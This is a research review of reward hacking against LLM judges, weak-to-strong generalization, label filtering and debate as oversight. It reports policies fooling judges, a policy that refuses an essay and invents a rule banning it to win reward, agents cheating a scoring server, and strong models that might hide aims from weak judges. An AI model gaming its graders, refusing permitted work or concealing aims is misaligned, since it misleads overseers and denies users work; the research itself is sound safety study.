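Accuracy on the held-out problems never rose by more than four points in any pairing, although the judges' verdicts suggested larger gains. By step 150 the smallest Qwen2.5 judge accepted nearly all of the 0.5B policy's held-out answers, up from 68%, though only 9% of them were right. The 7B Qwen judge was the only one whose false acceptance rate settled near one half, and accuracy under it stayed at its starting level.

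Accuracy might have stayed flat only because these policies could not improve in such a short training run. To check, Wang repeated the training with the answer key in place of the judge. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its earlier lack of improvement was due to the judges. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which is within the noise, so its flat accuracy under the stronger judges is little evidence against them. Its collapse under the weaker judges can be attributed to them, because it stayed at about 32% when trained on the answer key. On the original 200 problems, the 1.5B policy finished at 65% with the answer key, 61% with the 7B Qwen judge and 43% with the 1.5B judge.

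Even a developer who checked the training answers against a key could have been misled. The accuracy of those answers rose early on in 11 of the 12 pairings, for example from 50% to 72% for the 1.5B policy under the 7B Qwen judge. But training answers are sampled randomly, and a model often samples something worse than its own first choice. Wang checked four of the pairings and found that the policy was mostly giving its first choice more consistently, and that the first choices had hardly improved.

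The wrong answers that the judges accepted mostly contained ordinary mathematical mistakes. One was the miscounted total of Randy, Peter and Quincy's pictures, which the strongest judge accepted at step 57. Wang's team of AI agents classified 220 accepted wrong answers by their first error. Of these, 127 used the wrong method, such as adding instead of subtracting, 54 had an arithmetic slip, and 28 misread a number or a relation in the problem. Length didn't get wrong answers accepted either, since in nearly all the pairings the accepted ones were shorter than the rejected ones.

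Wang read 50 answers from the 1.5B policy late in training that the strongest judge had accepted but that were marked wrong. Of these, 12 were actually right, and the program that extracted the final answer had picked up the wrong number. The true gap between the strongest judge and the others is therefore slightly larger than the table shows.

### A model that grades itself

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used no separate judge. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered each grade-school problem four times and graded its own answers without an answer key. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the model accepted 93.8% of its answers on the full test set, up from 71.6%, while its true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

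That accuracy is so low because Zhou made the model answer without first reasoning at length. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. If the policy is right 20% of the time, the gap is at most 80 points, and Zhou measured 73.5. When the same model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap was 8.6 points. A policy that is already right almost every time produces few wrong answers for a judge to pass, so judge hacking is worst on tasks at the edge of the policy's ability, which are also the tasks on which developers most want it to improve.

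As a control, Zhou kept the data and training method the same but rewarded answers for matching the answer key. The model's accuracy then rose by three points, and the gap between its pass rate and its accuracy did not widen. Optimizing against the judge had therefore inflated the verdicts.

The wrong answers also fooled models that were not involved in the training. A Qwen3 judge with 14 billion parameters accepted 77% of them, up from 57% before training. A panel of three models from different companies, which passed an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55%. Training against the panel itself raised its false acceptance rate from 41% to 73%. Replacing the judge with a panel that shares its weak spots is therefore a poor defence, at least when all the judges grade by reading a finished solution.

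Hacking doesn't always develop. With a Gemma model as both policy and judge, hacking developed in three of five training runs.

Selection alone can produce the same effect. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each coding task and kept the one the model itself judged best. With one program per task, the pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 points. With 16 to choose from, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the real tests rose from 27% to 29%.

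### Judges in medicine and science

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended medical and scientific questions, which have no answer key as grade-school mathematics does. Instead, a judge decides which items on a checklist an answer satisfies. They compared GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older judge, with gpt-oss-120b, a much stronger one. They used a panel of three frontier models as the reference, so the results measure disagreement with better judges, which is only a proxy for error.

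Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about twice as many items as gpt-oss-120b in medicine and nearly four times as many in science. Over the course of training it gave about seven times as many wrong credits. Mahmoud and colleagues also tracked the items that each judge had just started to credit, which show what the policy is learning. Under GPT-4o-mini, the share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under gpt-oss-120b, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

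On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The other policy was still improving at the end.

Even training against the strong judge didn't guarantee better answers. When frontier models compared whole answers without the checklist, they preferred the untrained model's answers, because training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Part of the damage therefore came from the checklist and would remain even with a perfect judge.

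### Is it the judge or the capability gap?

A trusted judge may have to grade several generations of stronger policies. If how badly a policy can hack the judge depends on the judge's own ability, a developer could test the judge once and know roughly what to expect. But the same judge would become easier to hack with every new policy if hacking depends on the capability gap between the two.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) favour the view that hacking depends on the gap in ability between judge and policy. They describe hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the policy, and in their baseline without debate, reward rose while accuracy fell. When they weakened the judge further, the policy hacked it sooner. But weakening a judge also widens the gap, so this result could be due to either the gap or the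 judge's own weakness.

Wang's design separates the two by pairing different judges with different policies. The 3B Qwen judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, in both parameters and skill. If the gap decides, the 3B judge should have held out longer. But its policy hacked it 2.6 times sooner, measured by the step at which the judge accepted 30% of the wrong answers it would originally have caught. By the end, the 3B judge was accepting about 82% of those answers and the 7B judge about 41%. A second comparison of this kind came out the same way.

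Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC at the start were hacked less deeply (a correlation of −0.69). The judge's lead over the policy was more weakly correlated with the depth of hacking (−0.30). A judge's ability depends on more than its size, however. Among the judges with seven or eight billion parameters, training overcame 37% of Qwen's original resistance, 67% of Llama's and 85% of OLMo's.

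Twelve pairings are too few to decide between the two explanations. The 95% intervals for the first and second correlations, −0.94 to −0.14 and −0.80 to 0.34, overlap widely. The pairings also share judges and policies, so they provide less information than 12 independent experiments would. With only two policies, Wang's measure of the lead is a rescaled AUC minus one of two constants, so the two explanations make nearly the same predictions.

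A judge's AUC also depends on the policy it is judging. All four judges that Wang paired with both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. A more capable policy may therefore make hacking easier by writing mistakes that are harder to spot, which would make the judge look worse in the data.

Only one pairing had a judge smaller than the policy, the 0.6B Qwen3 judge with the 1.5B policy. Wang found no sign of a gap effect there, but the pairing could hardly have shown one. The judge came from a newer model family and solved 58.5% of the problems itself, compared with 61% for the policy, so there was hardly any gap to test. The judge that Wang compared it with was also already passing nearly every wrong answer, which left almost no room for a worse result.

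Other studies varied the policy and kept the judge the same. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters overoptimized a reward model about equally. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against GPT-4o-mini. For all three, the share of wrong credits started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Zhou's model graded itself, so the policy and judge were equally strong, and it still hacked its judge thoroughly.

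Most of this evidence points to the judge's own ability, but it comes from a narrow range. One result in Gupta and Joshi's survey points the other way: before any training against it, a judge without an answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The case that matters most to a developer with an ageing trusted judge is a policy far more able than the judge, and a crossed experiment for such policies would have to be much larger than Wang's.

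### Do reasoning judges hold up better?

Judges are usually more accurate when they write out their reasoning before giving a grade. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested whether this protects them in training. It used the strong model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges, some with reasoning and some without, on its grades for general user requests. These judges then provided the rewards for training three policies for up to 1,200 steps.

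Every judge that did not reason failed in the way Gao and colleagues had described. The policies came close to their judge's top score of 9, while their gold score rose and then dropped. With larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, the gold score peaked higher and dropped later.

With reasoning judges of four and eight billion parameters, the gold score kept rising. It rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then sharply, because the policy had found a trick that also worked on the gold judge. Asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, a policy with eight billion parameters refused, saying that writing essays was against the rules. It then added a line marking the end of its reply, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule banning exactly this request. All 100 outputs that the researchers read used this strategy. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions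 to warn against it, but the strategy still worked. On the creative writing part of a public benchmark, graded by GPT-4.1, the same policy won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The judges' accuracy before training did not predict how well the policies trained with them would do. A reasoning judge with four billion parameters agreed with the gold standard slightly less than a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion (85.9 against 87.8 out of 100), but the policies trained with it scored far higher with the gold judge. Reasoning judges that had never seen the gold standard's reasoning failed in the same way as the non-reasoning ones. One explanation is that a judge trained to copy another model's reasoning also copies its weak spots, so the same outputs fool both. Results on other tasks are also mixed. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking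 During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that judges with similar accuracy before training could differ during it, that more capable judges lost less accuracy, and that reasoning helped one judge and hurt another.

Zhou's experiments suggest that what the judge reasons about matters more than whether it reasons. The Qwen3 judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute each one. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2% on 128 test problems. False acceptance stayed at zero when Zhou trained the policy with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate's answer.

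This defence only works if the judge can do the task. The judge in these tests solved 93% of the problems on its own when it was free to reason. On the harder coding tasks, an eight-billion-parameter judge's pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 38 points, and writing its own solution first cut that gap to 23. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, writing a solution first widened the gap from 59 points to 64.

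## Can a strong model learn more than its weak judge knows?

A strong model trained on a weak model's labels often ends up more accurate than the weak model, which researchers call *weak-to-strong generalization*. A developer can use this by having a trusted judge label a fixed set of examples, rather than score a policy's answers throughout training, and then training a strong model on those labels, either to do the task itself or to serve as a better judge. On tasks with clear right answers, this method has recovered much of the accuracy lost by training on weak labels. It has done much worse at predicting which of two replies people prefer, the task closest to judging.

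### Measuring what the student recovers

In the usual experiment, researchers train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels. The teacher labels new examples, and a much larger model, the student, learns from those labels, mistakes included. Finally, the researchers train another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find the ceiling, which is how well the student could have done.

The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

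PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The weak judge in the earlier example graded 68% of solutions correctly. If a strong model would reach 82% after training on correct labels but reaches 75% after training on the weak judge's labels, its PGR is (75 − 68) / (82 − 68), or 50%. A strong model that only matches the weak judge has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

Training pushes the student to reproduce the labels it is given, so it isn't obvious why the PGR should ever be above 0. But a large model may have already learned most of what it needs during *pretraining*, the initial training on huge amounts of text. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The weak labels would then only have to indicate which of the things it has learned the developer wants it to use.

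### GPT-4 with a much weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text or whether one sentence follows from another, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their teachers, but almost none with the smallest teachers, and for a given teacher, larger students recovered less.

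The third task was reward modelling, or predicting which reply human raters had preferred, on the data OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was not much weaker. In the example above, a PGR of 10% would raise the judge's accuracy from 68% to 69.4%. For a developer with a trusted judge, the reward modelling result matters most, because a pairwise judge does the same job as these reward models.

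Burns and colleagues improved all three results, each with a different method. On language tasks, they added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradict the label. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt smaller students. In chess, it helped to have the weak model train a slightly larger one, which then trained a larger one, and so on up to the strong student. This did nothing for reward modelling. There, first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring the raters' preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points to the PGR. Also stopping the training at the best moment brought the PGR to 30–40%, but the researchers needed the correct labels to find that moment.

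### When the student corrects its teacher and when it copies the errors

A strong model seems to need pretraining to outperform its weak teacher. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. Early snapshots did not outperform their weak teachers, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on. In the paper's mathematical model, a student that starts from random settings learns nothing useful even from correct labels. A pretrained student improves at first, then levels off at a point that depends on the teacher's bias.

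Awano and Suzuki (2026) give a similar account for reward models in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small two-layer networks. Their student starts with a rough region that contains the relevant feature, but not the exact feature. If that region has *s* dimensions, the student needs about *s*^1.5 weakly labelled examples to find the feature, however many dimensions the input has. The teacher's errors limit how precisely the student can find it.

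The labels are still needed, because a model can't guess which of its concepts the developer has in mind. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for training a model without outside labels. In one test, the better of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, because nothing about the idea of a good poem suggests that it should mention the sun. Human preferences between chatbot replies may also depend partly on conventions that a strong model has no reason to assume. That would help explain the poor reward-modelling results, although Burns and colleagues left the question open.

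Random errors do less harm than consistent ones here too, because the student can't predict which labels are wrong and the easiest pattern to learn is the correct one. If the teacher approves every answer longer than 300 words, the student can learn that rule as easily as the right one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, showed mathematically for linear models that a student can filter out the random noise left over from its teacher's training. Weak judges also have consistent biases, such as favoring long answers, which this filtering does not remove.

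One result in the theory, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) sets out, ties the student's gain to how much it disagrees with its teacher:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (disagreement − ε)

Here ε is a remainder that is small under favourable conditions. A student that reproduces its teacher perfectly is no more accurate than its teacher. Disagreement with the teacher indicates improvement only if those conditions hold, which usually include the student being able to represent the right answer.

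In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some of the teachers' errors. Larger students copied fewer. That is encouraging for a developer whose trusted judge falls further behind each new policy, but the chess results show that a larger student doesn't always recover more.

Training for too long makes the student more likely to copy the teacher's mistakes. When the gap between teacher and student was large, Burns and colleagues saw the student's accuracy rise and then fall during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points to the PGR. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) suggests this happens because too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget difficult skills that it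 learned in pretraining and that the teacher never had.

Limiting the number of labels can have the same effect as stopping early. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a linear teacher and student with identical abilities and trained the student until it fit the labels as well as it could. The student still outperformed the teacher, but only with an intermediate number of labels. With too few it learned too little, and with too many it absorbed the teacher's noise. A developer therefore has to decide when to stop without correct labels to check against, as with the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied.

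### Learning preferences from weak labels since 2023

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with eight billion parameters on labels from teachers with one to two billion. They used six datasets of human or AI preferences, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested each student on the dataset it had learned from and on the other two of the same kind.

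A student trained on one helpfulness dataset, UltraFeedback, recovered 73% of the gap on that dataset. It was 5.8 points more accurate than its teacher on a second dataset, but only 0.6 points more accurate on a third, from Anthropic. Another student was three points less accurate than its teacher on the dataset it was trained on. On average, students scored 1 point below the ceiling on their own dataset and 6.4 points below it on the others. Le and colleagues attribute only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points to the weak labels, because a student trained on correct labels from one dataset also does badly on the rest. They reduced both shortfalls with a penalty for changing the student's internal representations too much during training.

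These results look better than the 10% from 2023, but the test was also easier. The reported figures imply that the ceiling was never more than about five points above the teacher, and in one case it was less than a tenth of a point above. In that case, a student that beat its teacher by 0.8 points scored a PGR of about 1,000%, which means little because the teacher was already so close to the ceiling.

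In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study from Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a wider gap, with a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of four billion. They spent seven days tuning four known methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

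One of the agents' methods estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples, based on the teacher's confidence and whether the untrained student agrees. It then combines the teacher's label with the student's own prediction, giving the label less weight where the teacher seems unreliable.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method worked in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. Wen and colleagues tested the method that reweights the teacher's labels by applying it to Claude Sonnet 4 with preference data from Anthropic's production systems. Accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The untrained model's judgments on this data were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that their way of eliciting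 those judgments was too simple.

The PGR of 0.97 also depended on feedback that a developer who needed the method wouldn't have. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct labels and returned a PGR. Some used this to cheat, and the researchers disqualified those entries. For preferences, weak-to-strong training can close nearly the whole gap on small models when someone can keep checking the results against correct labels, but it has not yet done so on a production model.

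### Trust functions: choosing which labels to believe

A weak teacher usually gets some labels right and others wrong, so a developer could train the student only on the labels that are probably right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) do this with a small neural network that predicts whether each label is correct. "Trust" here means the probability that a label is right and has nothing to do with the teacher's motives.

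The teacher first answers questions whose correct answers are known, and the researchers record its internal state at the last word of each answer. The small network learns to tell from this state whether the answer was right. It then scores the teacher's answers to new questions, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring answers. Internal states can be more informative than the teacher's stated confidence, because models are often confident when they are wrong.

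Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this in three domains. For general knowledge, they trained the network on one set of multiple-choice questions and applied it to five others. For mathematics, they trained it on one collection of problems and used it to score answers to a harder one. For chess, they used two separate samples from one collection of puzzles. The table shows the student's accuracy, in percent, after each kind of training. The random labels are teacher answers picked without filtering.

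| Domain | Teacher and student | Teacher | Student, untrained | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Knowledge | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
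| Chess | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues call the method "near-lossless" when a statistical test finds no difference between filtered weak labels and correct ones. By that test, filtered labels did at least as well as correct labels in 13 of the 20 teacher-student pairings. The clearest exception is the OLMo2 models in chess, which are still 13 points short in the last row.

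Their measure also differs from the PGR because it starts from the untrained student rather than the teacher. In the last row, the student recovers 76% by their measure but only 50% by the PGR. In the first row, the PGR makes the method look better than it is, since the untrained student already covers 78% of the distance from teacher to ceiling. When a student starts out better than its teacher, a high PGR is a poor measure of what the weak labels contributed.

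Weak labels beat correct ones in chess with the Qwen3 models, mostly because of how the puzzles were chosen. The filter favours easier puzzles, while the comparison with correct labels used a random selection of the same size. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official ones, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the teacher's moves and well above the 39.9% from the random selection. A developer who had correct labels could presumably also gain from choosing examples this way. Some of the teacher's "wrong" moves were also good, and about two thirds of the wrong moves that passed the filter led to a forced win.

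The method needs a fair amount of ground truth. The network has to learn from questions with known answers in the same format as the new ones, and it became much less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A developer who wants a guaranteed error rate also needs a small set of correct labels from the target task to choose how strict the filter should be. In one test with a limit of 10% wrong labels, the filter kept only 16% of the examples.

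None of the three domains involves grading another model's work. A developer could train such a network on verdicts about code that has tests and then apply it to verdicts about essays or research plans. The format would be the same, but code differs from essays much more than one set of multiple-choice questions differs from another.

### The most accurate teacher is not always the best one

Li and Cai (2026) proved in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that the most accurate of several trusted models can be the wrong one for a developer to choose, because a student inherits only the errors it can learn.

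Suppose two judges score essays. The first has a mean squared error of 10, of which 9 comes from erratic reactions that the student can't reproduce and 1 from a preference for long essays that it can. The second has an error of 4, all of it from a preference for long essays. If the student would have an error of 1 even with perfect labels, it ends up with an error of 2 after learning from the first judge and 5 after learning from the second, so the less accurate judge produces the better student. In an example from Li and Cai, two groups of teachers have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

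More unlabelled data doesn't help the developer tell which judge is better. Li and Cai describe two situations in which the judges' labels are identical and only the unknown truth differs. Training on the first judge's labels increases the squared error by 1 in one situation and reduces it by 3 in the other. The developer therefore needs some correct labels to choose the right judge, and how many depends mainly on the number of judges being compared, not on the size of the student.

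The proofs cover squared error and students that learn linearly, for example by adjusting only the last layer of a network, so they don't cover fully retraining a language model. Evidence from language models is mixed on whether the strongest teacher is the best one. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) compared 30 teachers and six students on six tasks and found that the strongest teacher was not always the best source of training answers, even when every answer was correct. But in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a student that learned how much weight to give each of several teachers usually gave the most to the most accurate one, without any information about their accuracy. Accuracy is a reasonable first guide, but a developer who can get a few hundred correct labels would do better to train a small student on each judge's labels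 and compare the students.

### A willing student and a fixed set of labels

These experiments assume that the student will use what it knows, and their students are mostly pretrained models with no suspected motive to hold anything back. A strong model with aims of its own could fit the weak judge's labels wherever the judge can tell right from wrong and do something else where the judge can't. If a developer trusted the weak judge only because it was too weak to scheme, that reason doesn't apply to a strong judge trained on its labels.

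There may still be other grounds for trust. A pretrained model that has only learned from a fixed set of labels has had less chance to develop hidden aims than an agent after months of reinforcement learning on long tasks. Whether that is enough to justify trust depends on how such aims arise. A good PGR is not evidence either way, because researchers measure it on questions they can check.

Even a student with no bad intentions may generalize less well in future than in these tests. Burns and colleagues warn that their students had probably seen many of the tasks in human-written text during pretraining, which makes the right answers easier to draw out than skills beyond the human level would be. They also expect future models to be very good at predicting what their supervisors would say, so those models could learn to imitate a supervisor, errors included, more easily than today's models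 do.

The other assumption is that the labels are fixed, so the student can't search for new errors as a policy does in reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues found that students almost always outperformed their teachers, while in Wang's experiments on judge hacking, the policies failed to improve or got much worse. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so the difference between fixed labels and live grading is probably not the only reason their results differ.

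Reinforcement learning is less of a problem if the weak model writes its answer in advance. In their mathematics experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the student with GRPO, the same method that Wang used, but on answers that the teacher had already written. The student can't persuade the teacher to accept a different answer. Zhou's judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate's solution resisted hacking for the same reason. This works for tasks with a short final answer but is of little use for essays, where there are many good answers and the judge has to read the one it gets.

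For open-ended work, the remaining option is to train a strong judge on the weak judge's labels and then train the policy against the strong judge. Burns and colleagues left that second stage for later research, and Le and colleagues only used their reward models to pick the best of four answers. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models tolerate more optimization, which is a reason to expect some benefit. But the policy could still learn to exploit any consistent error that the strong judge copied from the weak one, and picking from four answers is far too little optimization to reveal such errors. A direct test would train the same policy separately against the weak judge, a strong judge trained on its labels, and a strong judge trained on correct labels, and measure the policy's true accuracy throughout each run.

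## How far can critiques from a strong untrusted model help a weak judge?

A strong model can also help a weak judge grade by pointing out flaws for it to check. In experiments where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, a single critique raised the judge's score by at least 14 points out of 100. In training, a policy took much longer to start hacking a weaker judge when the judge had a critic's help. Critiques did little for judges that didn't check them, and researchers have hardly tested critics that try to mislead the judge.

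### Checking one point

Suppose a 300-line program works except when its input is an empty list. A weak judge working alone has to find the empty list among all the possible inputs to catch the bug. If a stronger model suggests that input, the judge only has to trace the program once. The judge doesn't have to trust the stronger model, because an invented bug would not show up in the trace.

Critiques are better at showing that an answer is wrong than that it is right, because a single error is enough to reject it. This suits developers who mainly want to reduce false acceptances. But if the critic reports no errors, the judge can't check whether that's true without grading the whole answer itself.

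In *debate*, two strong models argue before a weaker judge, and each is rewarded for persuading the judge, so each gains from exposing the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to refute and that both models would therefore do best by telling the truth. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which only one strong model argues before the judge. They either assign the consultant an answer to defend, which may be wrong, or let it choose its own.

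*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) recounts how theorists have designed debate rules under which the judge provably reaches the right verdict. One difficulty is the *obfuscated argument*, an argument for a false conclusion with so many steps that the honest side can tell it contains a mistake but can't find it. A set of rules called prover-estimator debate made some progress on this problem.

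### Early experiments

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with models that had not been trained for it. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for one of two answers to questions from nine tasks, and judges of varying strength chose between the answers. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. But consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

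Debate did not always beat a judge working alone. It helped when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, though most of that benefit may come from passing on information. Judges did better still when they read the article themselves. When everyone had the same information, debate slightly helped GPT-3.5 and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, while Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without it.

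One result from the same study looks better for debate as a source of reward. When a consultant chose its own answer, the judge was about as likely to believe a wrong answer as a right one. With an opponent present, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often, but it also accepted somewhat fewer right ones.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by four points, while training consultants did not raise it. The judge was nearly as accurate as with debate when it read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. So the debaters' replies to each other added little, either because they were poor or because the judge couldn't use them.

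### One critique in five pairings

Elasky and colleagues studied judges that could see everything the debaters saw. A strong model wrote an answer, and a second copy of the model critiqued it and could choose whether to agree. The two copies then argued for two more rounds before a weaker judge gave its verdict. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, graded by hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one.

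The table gives each judge's macro-F1, out of 100, under four conditions. The figures come from the post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

| Strong model and judge | Task | Answer only | Answer and its author's defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
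| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

In consultancy, the judge sees the answer and its author's defence. Full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings. It made no significant difference in the other two, where the data rule out gains of more than about three to five points.

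The gains came mostly from rejecting wrong answers. In the first pairing, the judge passed nearly two thirds of the wrong programs on its own and about 30% with one critique, without rejecting more of the correct ones. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one in eight puzzles on its own, but with a critique from Gemini 3.1 Pro it was the most accurate judge in the table.

Elasky and colleagues also tried replacing the weak judge in the first pairing with the strong model. Without a critique, the strong model scored 80.1 and the weak judge scored 66.1. One critique raised the weak judge's score to 84.6, above that of the strong model judging alone. The strong model scored 84.7 with a critique, so the choice of judge made almost no difference when both had one.

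Part of that recovery was due to the prompt. The original prompt told the judge to be skeptical and to work through an example of its own, which led the weak judge to reject many correct programs. With a simpler prompt, its score on answers alone rose to 74.6, while its score with a critique was 84.7, almost the same as before. The simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse, so it is not a general fix.

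Julian Michael, who has also worked on debate, commented on the post that macro-F1 could favour debate, because consultancy makes a judge agree more often and the measure penalizes lopsided verdicts. Elasky and colleagues replied that in the three successful pairings, full debate improved balanced accuracy by 13 to 14 points and raw accuracy by 8 to 11. Debate therefore still helped on these measures, but the gain is smaller if the developer cares about the total number of correct verdicts.

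The post's results are weaker on the mathematics problems it adds. Debate beat consultancy for two of the three pairings, but consultancy had made the judges worse than they were with the answer alone. Compared with the answer alone, a critique raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score from 64.1 to 70.9 but did not help the other two judges.

### Why critiques helped some judges and not others

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at classifying answers as right or wrong and the judge verifies the critic's points.

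Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic classified answers better than the judge did alone. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, so the judge had nothing to gain from its critiques. The strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so this alone can't explain the difference.

The judges also differed in how often they did their own checking. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself before reaching a correct verdict. In the three successful pairings, judges that saw a critique did their own checking at least 91% of the time. The gpt-oss judge did so 67% of the time when it saw only the answer, but 16% when it also saw a critique. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 61% to 25%. When given a critique, these two judges mostly summarized it.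 Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell from this experiment which one matters more.

One successful case was a problem called "Construct a tree", which asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The program first checked for impossible inputs by testing whether *s* was less than *n*. This test is too weak because the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. That sum comes from a star, in which every node except the root hangs directly from the root, so the root's subtree contains all *n* nodes and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees contains one.

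Without a critic, the judge traced the three sample inputs and one trivial case, and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out for itself, then tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, an input that neither debater had traced. The program built a tree with a sum of 5, and the judge rejected it. The program had failed six of its ten hidden tests.

In one failed case with the gpt-oss models, the program for a problem called "Blocked Points" printed 4 when *n* was 0, but the right answer was 1. The critic identified this case but misstated the program's output. The judge then made a table of checks that wrongly showed the program using a special rule for *n* = 0 and printing 1. It dismissed the objection with a stated confidence of 0.99.

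In the successful pairings, the later rounds of debate rarely changed the verdict, as judges that read only the first critique agreed with judges that read the whole debate 94 to 99% of the time. Stopping after one critique keeps the method cheap. In the first pairing, grading a program cost about 1.6 cents with the judge alone, 2.1 cents with one critique and 5.9 cents with a full debate.

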